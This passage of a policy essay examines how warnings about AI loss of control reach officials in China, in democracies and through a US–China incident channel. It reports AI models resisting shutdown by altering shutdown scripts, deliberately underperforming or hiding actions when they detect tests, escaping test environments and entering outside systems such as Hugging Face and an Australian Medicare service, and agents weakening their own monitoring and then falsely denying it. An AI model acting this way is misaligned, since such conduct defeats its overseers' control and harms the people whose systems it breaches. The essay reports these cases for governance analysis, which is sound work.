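The method is less reliable when the machine measures only a stand-in for what matters, as with the protein test that gave falsely high readings when melamine was added. It doesn't work at all for dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure. When a doctor sees a few cases of an unfamiliar pneumonia, or an engineer suspects that an AI system is behaving well only during tests, the warning is a judgement that others may reasonably dispute and that no instrument can settle. A regulator could require developers to report test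 scores, but if a licence depended on those scores, developers would have a reason to raise them without improving the system, just as county leaders have a reason to raise their reported growth rates.

Officials who have no number to report cannot inflate one, but they can still keep quiet about a worry. In the formula above, *q* is then close to zero, because an inspector cannot easily discover their silence. The leaked emails are therefore a better guide than the air monitors to warnings that don't involve a number. The emails suggest that a warning is most likely to stop with the officials it would embarrass, and that it is more likely to get through if the person who gives it can reach someone who does not depend on those officials.

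## China's channels for warnings about AI risk

In 1959, an official who reported a poor harvest contradicted the party's leaders. China's leaders today have themselves named loss of human control over AI as a danger, so an engineer who reported that a system was slipping out of control would not be contradicting them. It is much less clear whom the engineer should tell, and what that person would have to do about it.

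### What the leaders have said

The risk of AI escaping human control first appeared in official policy in September 2024, in an AI safety framework drawn up under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The framework warned that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added a sudden leap in the AI's intelligence to this scenario, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

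Qiushi, the party's theory journal, went further in November 2026. A summary on its website, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop goals people did not intend and threaten human survival. A companion piece, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), acknowledges that governance keeps falling behind the technology. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called the warning the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view, and it does not call for anyone to slow down.

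The government has also refused to slow AI development, as Rao reported in September in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). That month Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. He proposed a platform to monitor risks and give early warning, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). However, his first concern was that hostile forces would use AI to spread political rumours.

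The American analyst Channing Lee concludes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that Chinese officials worry most about AI weakening the party's control over information and society. They also recognise that an AI might escape human control altogether, but the scientists who study this have far less authority than the security and industry ministries. The phrase "human control" can refer to either worry. A report that a model could fake a speech by a senior leader would probably interest the security ministry at once, but a report that a model was hiding its abilities from its testers might struggle to reach anyone powerful.

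### What the rules require

A national standards committee, TC260, published the third edition of the framework on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on Xinhua's website. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) frankly describes how models misbehave. Some refused to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script so that they could keep working. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did badly or concealed what they had done. Still others broke out of a test environment to raise their scores and entered real systems. The committee took these examples from industry reports, and the last closely resembles an incident that the American company OpenAI disclosed in July. Some of what Chinese officials know about this danger therefore seems to come from foreign companies' disclosures.

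The framework is voluntary, but the law scholar Wen Yuheng explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use it as a benchmark when supervising companies. TC260 makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority", though it also wants prompt action on risks to human survival. Its principle on loss of control calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, in nearly the same words as a Xinhua commentary on Xi's July speech. The principle doesn't name an office that would receive a warning.

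In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines call for developers to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. As AsiaOne describes them, they set no deadline for reporting incidents to a regulator and no penalty for failing to report them.

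Since November 2025, China's general cybersecurity rules have set binding deadlines for organisations that run networks to report any incident that officials would grade "relatively major" or worse.

| Who has the incident | Whom they must tell | Time limit | Time limit for passing the gravest cases to the national authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | The supervising department and the police | 1 hour | Half an hour |
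| A central government body | Its own cybersecurity office | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Any other network operator | The provincial branch of the CAC | 4 hours | 1 hour |

A full report must follow within 30 days after the incident ends. If a late, false or missing report leads to serious harm, the company and the people responsible face heavier punishment. A company that took reasonable precautions and reported on time may get a lighter penalty or none. These incentives are better than those of 1959, when an honest report of failure could ruin the official who sent it.

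The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the maximum fines. A company that neglects its security duties can now be fined up to 10 million yuan, and each responsible manager up to 1 million, if critical infrastructure loses its main functions as a result. The law also mentions AI for the first time, in an article that directs the state to support AI research, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring. The article does not require companies to report anything about their models. A foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law.

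### Seeing the danger

China has scientists who can test for loss of control. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, describes a study in which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested about 20 Chinese and Western models and reached conclusions much like those of Western laboratories. The researchers set two thresholds for each danger, a yellow line for caution and a red line that no model should cross. They found that no model had crossed a red line, but most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, has run its own safety tests since April 2024. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, singles out CAICT for updating its tests regularly.

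The state has made less progress on routine checks. In July 2026 another institute under the industry ministry began building a testing platform because existing ones did not meet the need, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The platform will cover 31 risks in five categories. An existing national standard for chatbots also lists 31 risks in five categories, which range from inciting subversion to discrimination and copyright infringement but do not include loss of control. If the institute uses the same list, a model could pass every test and still be dangerous in the way described in Qiushi.

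Wang Zhiwei, an official responsible for technical support at the CAC, acknowledged other gaps in September. He says in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors and weak safeguards still has to catch up. A researcher in the same report describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. That would be sensible, since it would not rely on companies' self-assessments alone. But regulators have many models to watch, with Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, citing a count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China.

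The models are also getting harder to test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the situation was probably fictional. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, its developer can honestly send the regulator a reassuring but misleading result.

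Outsiders see very little of what Chinese AI companies find in safety tests. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and found published safety test results for only 3.6% of them, as China Economic Review reported in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

| Published safety information | Models | Share |
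|---|---|---|
| A test result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| – of which available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Something, but no result matched to the model | 13 | 1.5% |
| None found | 813 | 94.9% |

(The 13 are what remains after subtracting the other groups.) The companies may have tested many of these models privately. The count begins in 2021, when publishing such tests was unusual anywhere, and treats minor variants the same as flagship models. Without a matching count for American companies, the count does not show that Chinese companies are more secretive. Still, nine published results by launch is very few for companies of this size.

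DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for severe risks without publishing the results, according to Lee. But in September 2025, eight months after releasing its R1 model, it published safety tests of the model alongside an article in Nature. Regulators may have known more about the model's safety than its users did.

### Reporting a near miss

Suppose an engineer finds that a model in testing has copied itself to another of the company's servers. She shuts it down within ten minutes, and nobody outside the company is affected. The reporting rules define an incident as an event that damages a network or its data and harms the country, society or the economy. To count as "relatively major", an incident must pass a threshold such as a leak of a million people's personal data or a direct loss of 5 million yuan. Her discovery meets none of these criteria, so the company apparently has no duty to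 report it, even though it may be a valuable warning.

China's rules on chatbots would not help either. Since August 2023, companies have had to submit a security assessment and register before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so a model can behave dangerously in a laboratory before the rules apply to it. If the model escaped and hacked another company, that could well be a reportable incident, but the clearest duty to report it would fall on the hacked company, which might not know where the attack came from.

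China's research ethics rules monitor work inside laboratories more closely than its other rules do. Since December 2023, institutions that do ethically sensitive research have had to set up review committees. These must review approved projects again at least once a year, or every six months for the riskiest kinds, which include highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health. A committee could learn of a near miss from these reviews, but it belongs to the institution it is reviewing, and six months is a long time in AI development.

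The engineer could report the problem herself. The Cybersecurity Law allows anyone to report conduct that endangers network security, and it requires officials to keep the person's identity secret and protect their rights. The Work Safety Law forbids employers to dismiss workers or cut their pay for reporting safety problems, but legislators wrote that law with mines and factories in mind, and a court probably would not apply it to a model that deceived its testers. If the company dismissed her, she could seek compensation or her job back through labour arbitration. These protections do not cover her if she goes to a journalist or a foreign researcher, and the company could accuse her of revealing trade secrets.

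China's treatment of software flaws shows an official preference for reporting upwards. Under rules from 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own product must tell the industry ministry within two days, and nobody may share details of an undisclosed flaw with a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. Late that year an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a program used worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it, which was then able to fix it. The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from a partnership on cyber threats for six months because the company had not informed the ministry promptly.

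A government has good reason to want early notice of a flaw that criminals could exploit, and publishing the flaw before a fix exists can do harm. The same is true of some AI dangers. But if the engineer may report only to the ministry and it does nothing, she has no other permitted way to warn anyone.

### Belief and action

The case for the Chinese system is strongest once a warning reaches a senior official who believes it. Companies need the state's permission to operate, so few would defy an order to withdraw a model. In July 2021 the CAC told app stores to remove Didi, the country's largest ride-hailing service, four days after its shares began trading in New York. A year later it fined the company about 8 billion yuan for breaking data rules. China has also updated its AI rules quickly, issuing three editions of the safety framework in just over two years. The latest came out two months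 after the OpenAI incident.

Getting an official to believe the engineer may be harder. Her company could reply that the model had only followed a badly written instruction, and the official would have no measurement to settle the dispute. He could ask the Shanghai laboratory or another expert body for an opinion. But if Lee is right that such scientists have little authority, their opinion may carry less weight than a large company's denial, especially if a ministry or city government depends on the product.

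Beijing also wants AI to spread quickly. Its "AI+" plan aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Local officials have strong reason to report progress towards such targets, as they did with growth, and a dangerous model in their city's hospitals would embarrass them. Companies are ambitious too. Zhipu, one of the largest developers, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. This is close to the self-improvement that TC260 says needs watching.

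How politically hard it is for officials to act on a warning depends greatly on what they would have to do. Stopping one company's model would fit Xi's policy, since he has said that humans must keep control, and officials could blame the company. A warning that all the leading companies were building something nobody could control would require the government to slow the whole industry, which means giving up a policy that Xi has championed. The second warning is more like Peng Dehuai's letter than like the milk scandal. The essays in Qiushi make it easier to write such a warning, but they contain no instruction for officials to act on it.

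### Help from outside

Chinese scientists can speak publicly about the danger of AI in general terms. In July 2026 Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told a forum there that there had always been a risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction (观察者网, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*, 2026). The People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, had published a dialogue with him about superintelligence that January.

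Employees can also say some things publicly. In September, a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote a widely read post about AI taking over his specialism. He thought other companies' models would end his career even if he slowed or sabotaged his own work. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a passage in which Liu breaks off a description of a communist future because he fears the censors. Neither Zeng nor Liu accused a named Chinese company of hiding a dangerous model. Such an accusation would be a much better test of the limits on speech.

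Official outlets report more freely on foreign failures. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), published on Qiushi's website, explains the incident in detail, takes the danger seriously and puts part of the blame on lax American policy. But a Chinese editor who received a similar story about a national champion would have to consider how the propaganda department might react. In 2008, the department restricted reporting on food safety to protect the Olympics.

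Courts offer little help against the state. The party leads them, and in the milk case they at first refused to accept the families' lawsuits. A judge might well award back pay to a dismissed engineer, but is very unlikely to order a ministry to investigate an AI model or publish information it holds.

Foreign researchers can supply some of the missing scrutiny without relying on Chinese whistleblowers or newspapers, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, made by Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than those of American models, but that the model appeared more resistant to some attacks than other Chinese open-weight models. In August the UK's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3, made by China's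 Moonshot, could get past the barriers of its test environment.

Testing by outsiders is an advantage that peasants in Xinyang did not have, but it comes late because outsiders can test only what a company has released, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded copies. TC260 notes that users can strip the safeguards from open models and that developers cannot repair every copy. Beijing can also easily dismiss foreign findings as American or British hostility, although a channel for AI incidents that it agreed on with Washington in September may help.

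### What earlier failures suggest

The rules set out what companies and officials are supposed to do, but they are too new to have much of a record. Any prediction of how companies and officials would behave in an emergency has to rely on other cases.

The most relevant precedent is probably China's reporting system for infectious disease. After SARS in 2003, the government set up an online network for hospitals to report dangerous infections directly to the national disease control centre, to stop local officials from suppressing bad news. When patients with an unfamiliar pneumonia appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, local health officials told hospitals to report to them first, and the network did not provide an early warning. The head of the national centre reportedly learned of the outbreak from documents leaked online.

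Doctors who warned each other risked punishment by the police. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor at a Wuhan hospital, told former classmates in a private chat about an illness that looked like SARS. Four days later the police made him sign a reprimand for spreading false statements. He died of covid in February 2020, and the police withdrew the reprimand in March after a national inquiry.

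The pneumonia network had modern technology and fast, direct reporting to Beijing, which the new cybersecurity rules are also meant to provide. It failed partly because the first cases required a judgement, and local officials took control of it. An engineer's worry about a model would also be a matter of judgement. The parallel is imperfect, since AI companies do not answer to a city health bureau and the largest have their own contacts in Beijing. But those contacts belong to the managers, who may have the most to lose from the warning.

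The other cases since 1978 give some reason to expect the central government to act quickly against a company once it has the facts and wants to act, but much less reason to expect it to get the facts in time. OpenAI came forward within a few days of the Hugging Face break-in, whereas in 2008 Shijiazhuang's government took 38 days to tell the province about the poisoned milk. A model that could copy itself to other computers might become impossible to contain in much less time than that.

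## Warnings about AI risk in democracies and between governments

Unlike an engineer in Beijing, an engineer in San Francisco who finds that a model has copied itself to another server can tell a newspaper with little fear of prison. But her employer may not have to report the near miss to anyone. Democracies have only recently begun to require such reports by law, and most of the requirements apply only after somebody gets hurt.

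### Duties to report

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Duty since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
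| India, cybersecurity directions | CERT-In, the national computer emergency team | 6 hours | In force since 2022, for cyber incidents only |

California's law covers companies that train the largest models. It counts four things as a critical safety incident: death or injury caused by someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

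The San Francisco engineer's model hurt nobody, so only the clause on deception could apply. That clause does not cover deception during a test designed to provoke it. The deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the company is the first to judge whether it does. If the model copied itself without deceiving anyone, the company apparently has nothing to report, much like a company in China.

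The EU comes closer to covering her case. The AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its harm. The code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed sets reporting deadlines by type of incident: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The code explicitly treats a model that copies its own weights out of the company as a possible cybersecurity breach, but a copy that never left the company might not count. The AI Act has separate deadlines for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules for these systems until at least December 2027.

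India has no general AI law. Its government published guidelines in November 2025 that propose a national database of AI incidents and rely mostly on voluntary measures. India's stricter cybersecurity directions require organisations to report suspicious activity affecting AI systems, so a company might have to report the engineer's discovery within six hours. But officials wrote the directions with hackers in mind, and a company could argue that they don't cover a model's own behaviour.

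The federal government has mainly tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but that December President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 binds companies unless Congress or a court sets it aside. Trump has shown little interest in a federal version of the law. At a summit in September 2026 he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

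These laws mostly help with the first four steps of the warning chain. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised yearly summary. SB 53 doesn't give the office the power to halt a model. The EU can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but has had that power only since August 2026. China is better equipped than California at the fourth step because its regulators can get a product removed within days.

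### Protection for people who speak out

SB 53 bars large AI developers from punishing employees who warn of a catastrophic danger. It protects only those whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and only if they go to a manager, a colleague with power to investigate, the state attorney general or a federal authority. A programmer on another team, or a safety researcher who calls a reporter, has to rely on other laws. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for warnings and tell anyone who uses it each month what they have done about the report.

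New York's general labour law protects workers who disclose a substantial danger to public health or safety, and the RAISE Act adds no protections specific to AI workers. In Congress, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers who report dangers to federal officials.

European law goes furthest in protecting whistleblowers. Under a 2019 directive, which has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, workers may report to their employer or directly to an authority. They also keep their protection if they go public after the authority has failed to act within about three months, or when the danger is imminent. This is the only one of these laws that deliberately includes the fifth step, letting workers tell the public if officials do nothing.

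India has the weakest protection for whistleblowers of the democracies discussed here. In 2002 Satyendra Dubey, an engineer on a national highway project, wrote to the prime minister about corruption and asked for his own name to be kept secret. Officials circulated the letter with his name on it. A gunman killed Dubey a year later in Gaya, Bihar. A court convicted three men of killing him during a robbery, but many Indians believed he was killed because of his letter. Parliament passed a whistleblower law in 2014, but the government did not bring it into force, and it covers wrongdoing by public servants, not companies.

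Press coverage helped American AI employees speak out before they had a law to protect them. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who thought OpenAI was handling the risks badly, had refused to sign. Within days of the article, OpenAI apologised and released former employees from the agreements. Even with a free press, a company as rich as OpenAI could frighten people into silence for years, and the practice ended only because a few of them accepted a large financial risk.

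### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). The number is partly a sign of openness, since a company that published nothing would have a count of zero. But the public learned about many of the cases months after they happened.

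One of these delays was serious. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, but the Australian government learned of the breach only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The delay lasted at least two months, longer than Shijiazhuang's government kept quiet about poisoned milk. This happened even though OpenAI is based in a democracy with a free press and was dealing with a friendly government. The harm was far smaller than in Shijiazhuang, though, and OpenAI may not have noticed the breach at once.

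California's law probably did not require a report, since nobody was hurt. Australia's data-breach law requires a report only from whoever holds the data, and only when people are likely to suffer serious harm. The duty to warn therefore fell on the victim, which did not know about the breach.

The table sets the 2026 cases beside two earlier ones, in which the alarm came from people outside the company's control.

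| Case | Who raised the alarm | What outsiders added |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Former employees | Vox's report, after which the company dropped them |
| Death of Adam Raine, 2025 | His parents | A lawsuit, after which OpenAI added parental controls |
| Medicare breach, June 2026 | OpenAI, after a delay | A public rebuke from the prime minister and plans for tighter rules |
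| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | OpenAI, within days | Louder calls for independent testing |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's own testers | Newspaper reports of deceptive behaviour |
| Agents that weakened their monitoring, October 2026 | OpenAI | Press coverage |

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents found the conversations and sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility but announced parental controls within about a week of the lawsuit. In October, California passed a law on companion chatbots.

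The agents that weakened their monitoring drew much less attention, although they are more relevant to loss of control. OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them, and one agent then falsely denied it. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), a news report, adds that the company had no satisfying explanation. Their behavior looks close to the fourth kind of incident in SB 53, but whether it legally counts again depends on whether it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

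OpenAI also acted on a warning from its own tests. It shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's alignment standards, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). No court or regulator ordered the company to do this, though fear of bad publicity may have helped. Stopping for a year while rivals carried on would be much harder for a company than giving up one product launch.

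In the four cases from 2026, reporters depended largely on OpenAI for what they knew about the models. They could publicise an incident and embarrass the company, but they could not see for themselves what had happened, as a reporter in Bihar could by walking through a village. Voters had even less influence over the Medicare breach. Australians can remove their prime minister, who called the breach "completely unacceptable", but OpenAI ran the model, and they had no more say over a company in California than Bengalis had over the government in London.

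### Inspectors at the company's invitation

Two AI companies have given some outside evaluators inside access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners American regulators station inside large banks. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not veto METR's reports but could require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that each group works within an agreed scope, and that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

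Someone from METR who sees an alarming test result can now tell the public without going through the company's managers. This improves on self-reporting, and similar independent inspection reduced exaggeration in Chinese counties. But unlike bank examiners, who have a legal right to enter a bank, these assessors depend on an agreement with the company. When factories in Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, the auditors reported convenient figures. AI assessors have reputations to protect and may well be more honest, but a company that disliked their reports could still choose different assessors next time.

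Delays in publishing an assessment matter more than redactions. A company has a legitimate reason to black out a technique that criminals could copy, and readers can see that something is missing. But if the company asks an assessor to wait two months before publishing, nobody outside knows that findings are being held back.

### How far the famine analogy holds

Sen's argument works best for harms like starvation, which people can see, recognise and quickly blame on someone. The Raine case was similar in that it had a victim, a family and a transcript.

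The danger from an AI model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere is in some respects more like the chronic hunger that Indian politicians neglected than like famine. There is nothing to photograph, few voters can judge the evidence, experts disagree about what it means, and most of it is held inside a company.

A simple formula shows why this matters to a politician:

electoral cost of ignoring a warning = *p* × *b* × *Ω*

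Here *p* is the chance that the harm becomes visible before the next election, *b* is the chance that voters then blame him for it, and *Ω* is the value he puts on staying in office. To use invented numbers, *p* might be 0.8 and *b* 0.7 after a failed monsoon, so he would expect to lose 0.56*Ω* by ignoring the warning. For a technical warning about an AI system, *p* might be 0.05 and *b* 0.2, which gives an expected loss of 0.01*Ω*. With these values, he has 56 times as much electoral reason to act on the drought, even if a newspaper reports both warnings accurately.

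The remedies differ too. Famine relief is cheap and well tested, and India did not put itself at a disadvantage to China by opening relief works in Maharashtra. Nobody has an equally reliable remedy for an AI model that conceals its abilities. A government that slows development gives up growth and perhaps military strength, and it may fear that a rival will overtake it.

Elections also deter neglect because voters can punish it afterwards. Congress politicians in the 1970s knew that voters would survive a famine and remember it, and Indians already remembered the Bengal famine. There has been no AI disaster on that scale. If the first one were so bad that people could not regain control, there might be no later election in which voters could punish anyone.

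In one respect, democracies should find AI risk easier to deal with than hunger. Famine and chronic hunger mostly kill the poor, so their victims need the sympathy of voters who are not at risk. India's elite could live comfortably beside chronic hunger for decades. Loss of control over AI could threaten everybody, including ministers and newspaper owners. In Besley and Burgess's model, nearly all citizens would count as vulnerable, which gives politicians a strong reason to act once people know about the danger.

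A defender of Sen can also reply that incidents and leaks turn a hidden danger into news. The best example is the hacking of Hugging Face by a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that calls for independent safety tests and common standards became more urgent afterwards. In the formula, a near miss raises *p*, because voters see a smaller harm before the large one. The Indian campaigners who won school meals did something similar when they linked chronic hunger to starvation.

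This reply is correct but incomplete. Democracies' advantage depends on near misses becoming public while they are still small, so this is what they most need to protect. Yet California's reporting duty mostly begins with death or injury, and OpenAI decided for itself when to describe its 19 cases. The incidents that come to light are also likely to be those that models concealed poorly, so a year with few reports could mean either that models had become safer or that they had become better at concealment.

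### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

When an AI agent accidentally breaks into a foreign computer, the victim's government may take it for an attack, and neither country's domestic law can solve the problem. The United States and China discussed an official AI dialogue when Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, but did not formalise it. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the first round of the dialogue, held that September while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent then told reporters that Washington had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

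Trump and Xi agreed to the channel at their summit in Washington a few days later. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) covers it in one sentence, saying that the two countries would "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but uses "AI". Both governments also promised another round of talks by the end of November.

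Neither text explains what the channel is for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called China's one-page statement light on details. In The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026), China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, instead emphasizes that the leaders agreed to use their AI dialogue well and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Two rivals can discuss misuse by criminals more easily than a failure in one of their own laboratories.

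Bessent set out a fuller agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of decisions, and to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. EconoTimes noted a week later that China's public summary did not list testing or human control. It also found that nobody had said who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert.

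The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes a little beyond Xi's agreement with President Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the report of this new agreement rests on Bessent's word. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records Xi's call for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but mentions no agreement on military decisions. Neither account mentions the incident channel. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge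 of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

Trump's other remarks in Shenzhen suggest that he sees the channel more as a substitute for rules than as a first step towards them. He warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent likewise said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

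Governments can define a threshold for reporting AI incidents, as they did for nuclear accidents. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government told nobody abroad until instruments at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. By September governments had drafted a convention that requires a country to notify others of any nuclear accident whose radiation might cross a border and affect safety there. The United States and China both belong to it. An AI agreement between them could start with a similar threshold, such as any case in which a model acts without permission on computers in the other country. That would cover a Medicare breach in Beijing or Washington, whether or not anyone was hurt.

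Such a treaty suits radiation better than AI for two reasons. Neighbours can measure radiation, so a government that doesn't report an accident will probably get caught, and a reactor fire doesn't look like an attack. An intrusion by an AI agent, however, may look exactly like espionage. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack. A phone call would help only a little, because a government that had launched a real attack would also say it was an accident. To be believed, the caller would have to share information that an attacker would withhold, such as the agent's logs or a list of the machines it had entered.

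That kind of detail is also useful to a competitor. In September three American agencies formally accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, and Beijing called the accusation groundless. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might start with limited, non-sensitive technical information. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that the two countries need only admit that both are vulnerable, even if they don't trust each other, and that the channel should have named contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents.

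Staffing matters because calls between the United States and China have gone unanswered before. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Officials who need permission from senior leaders before answering will be of little help during an incident that develops in minutes.

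The official on duty also has to know that something has happened. Lim and Kok observe that the plan leaves out private companies, which run the models. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, California would require the developer to tell an office in Sacramento within 15 days, but only if the break-in met the state's definition of an incident. For Washington to learn of the breach from China, the hospital would have to tell the Chinese authorities, and they would have to be willing to admit it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
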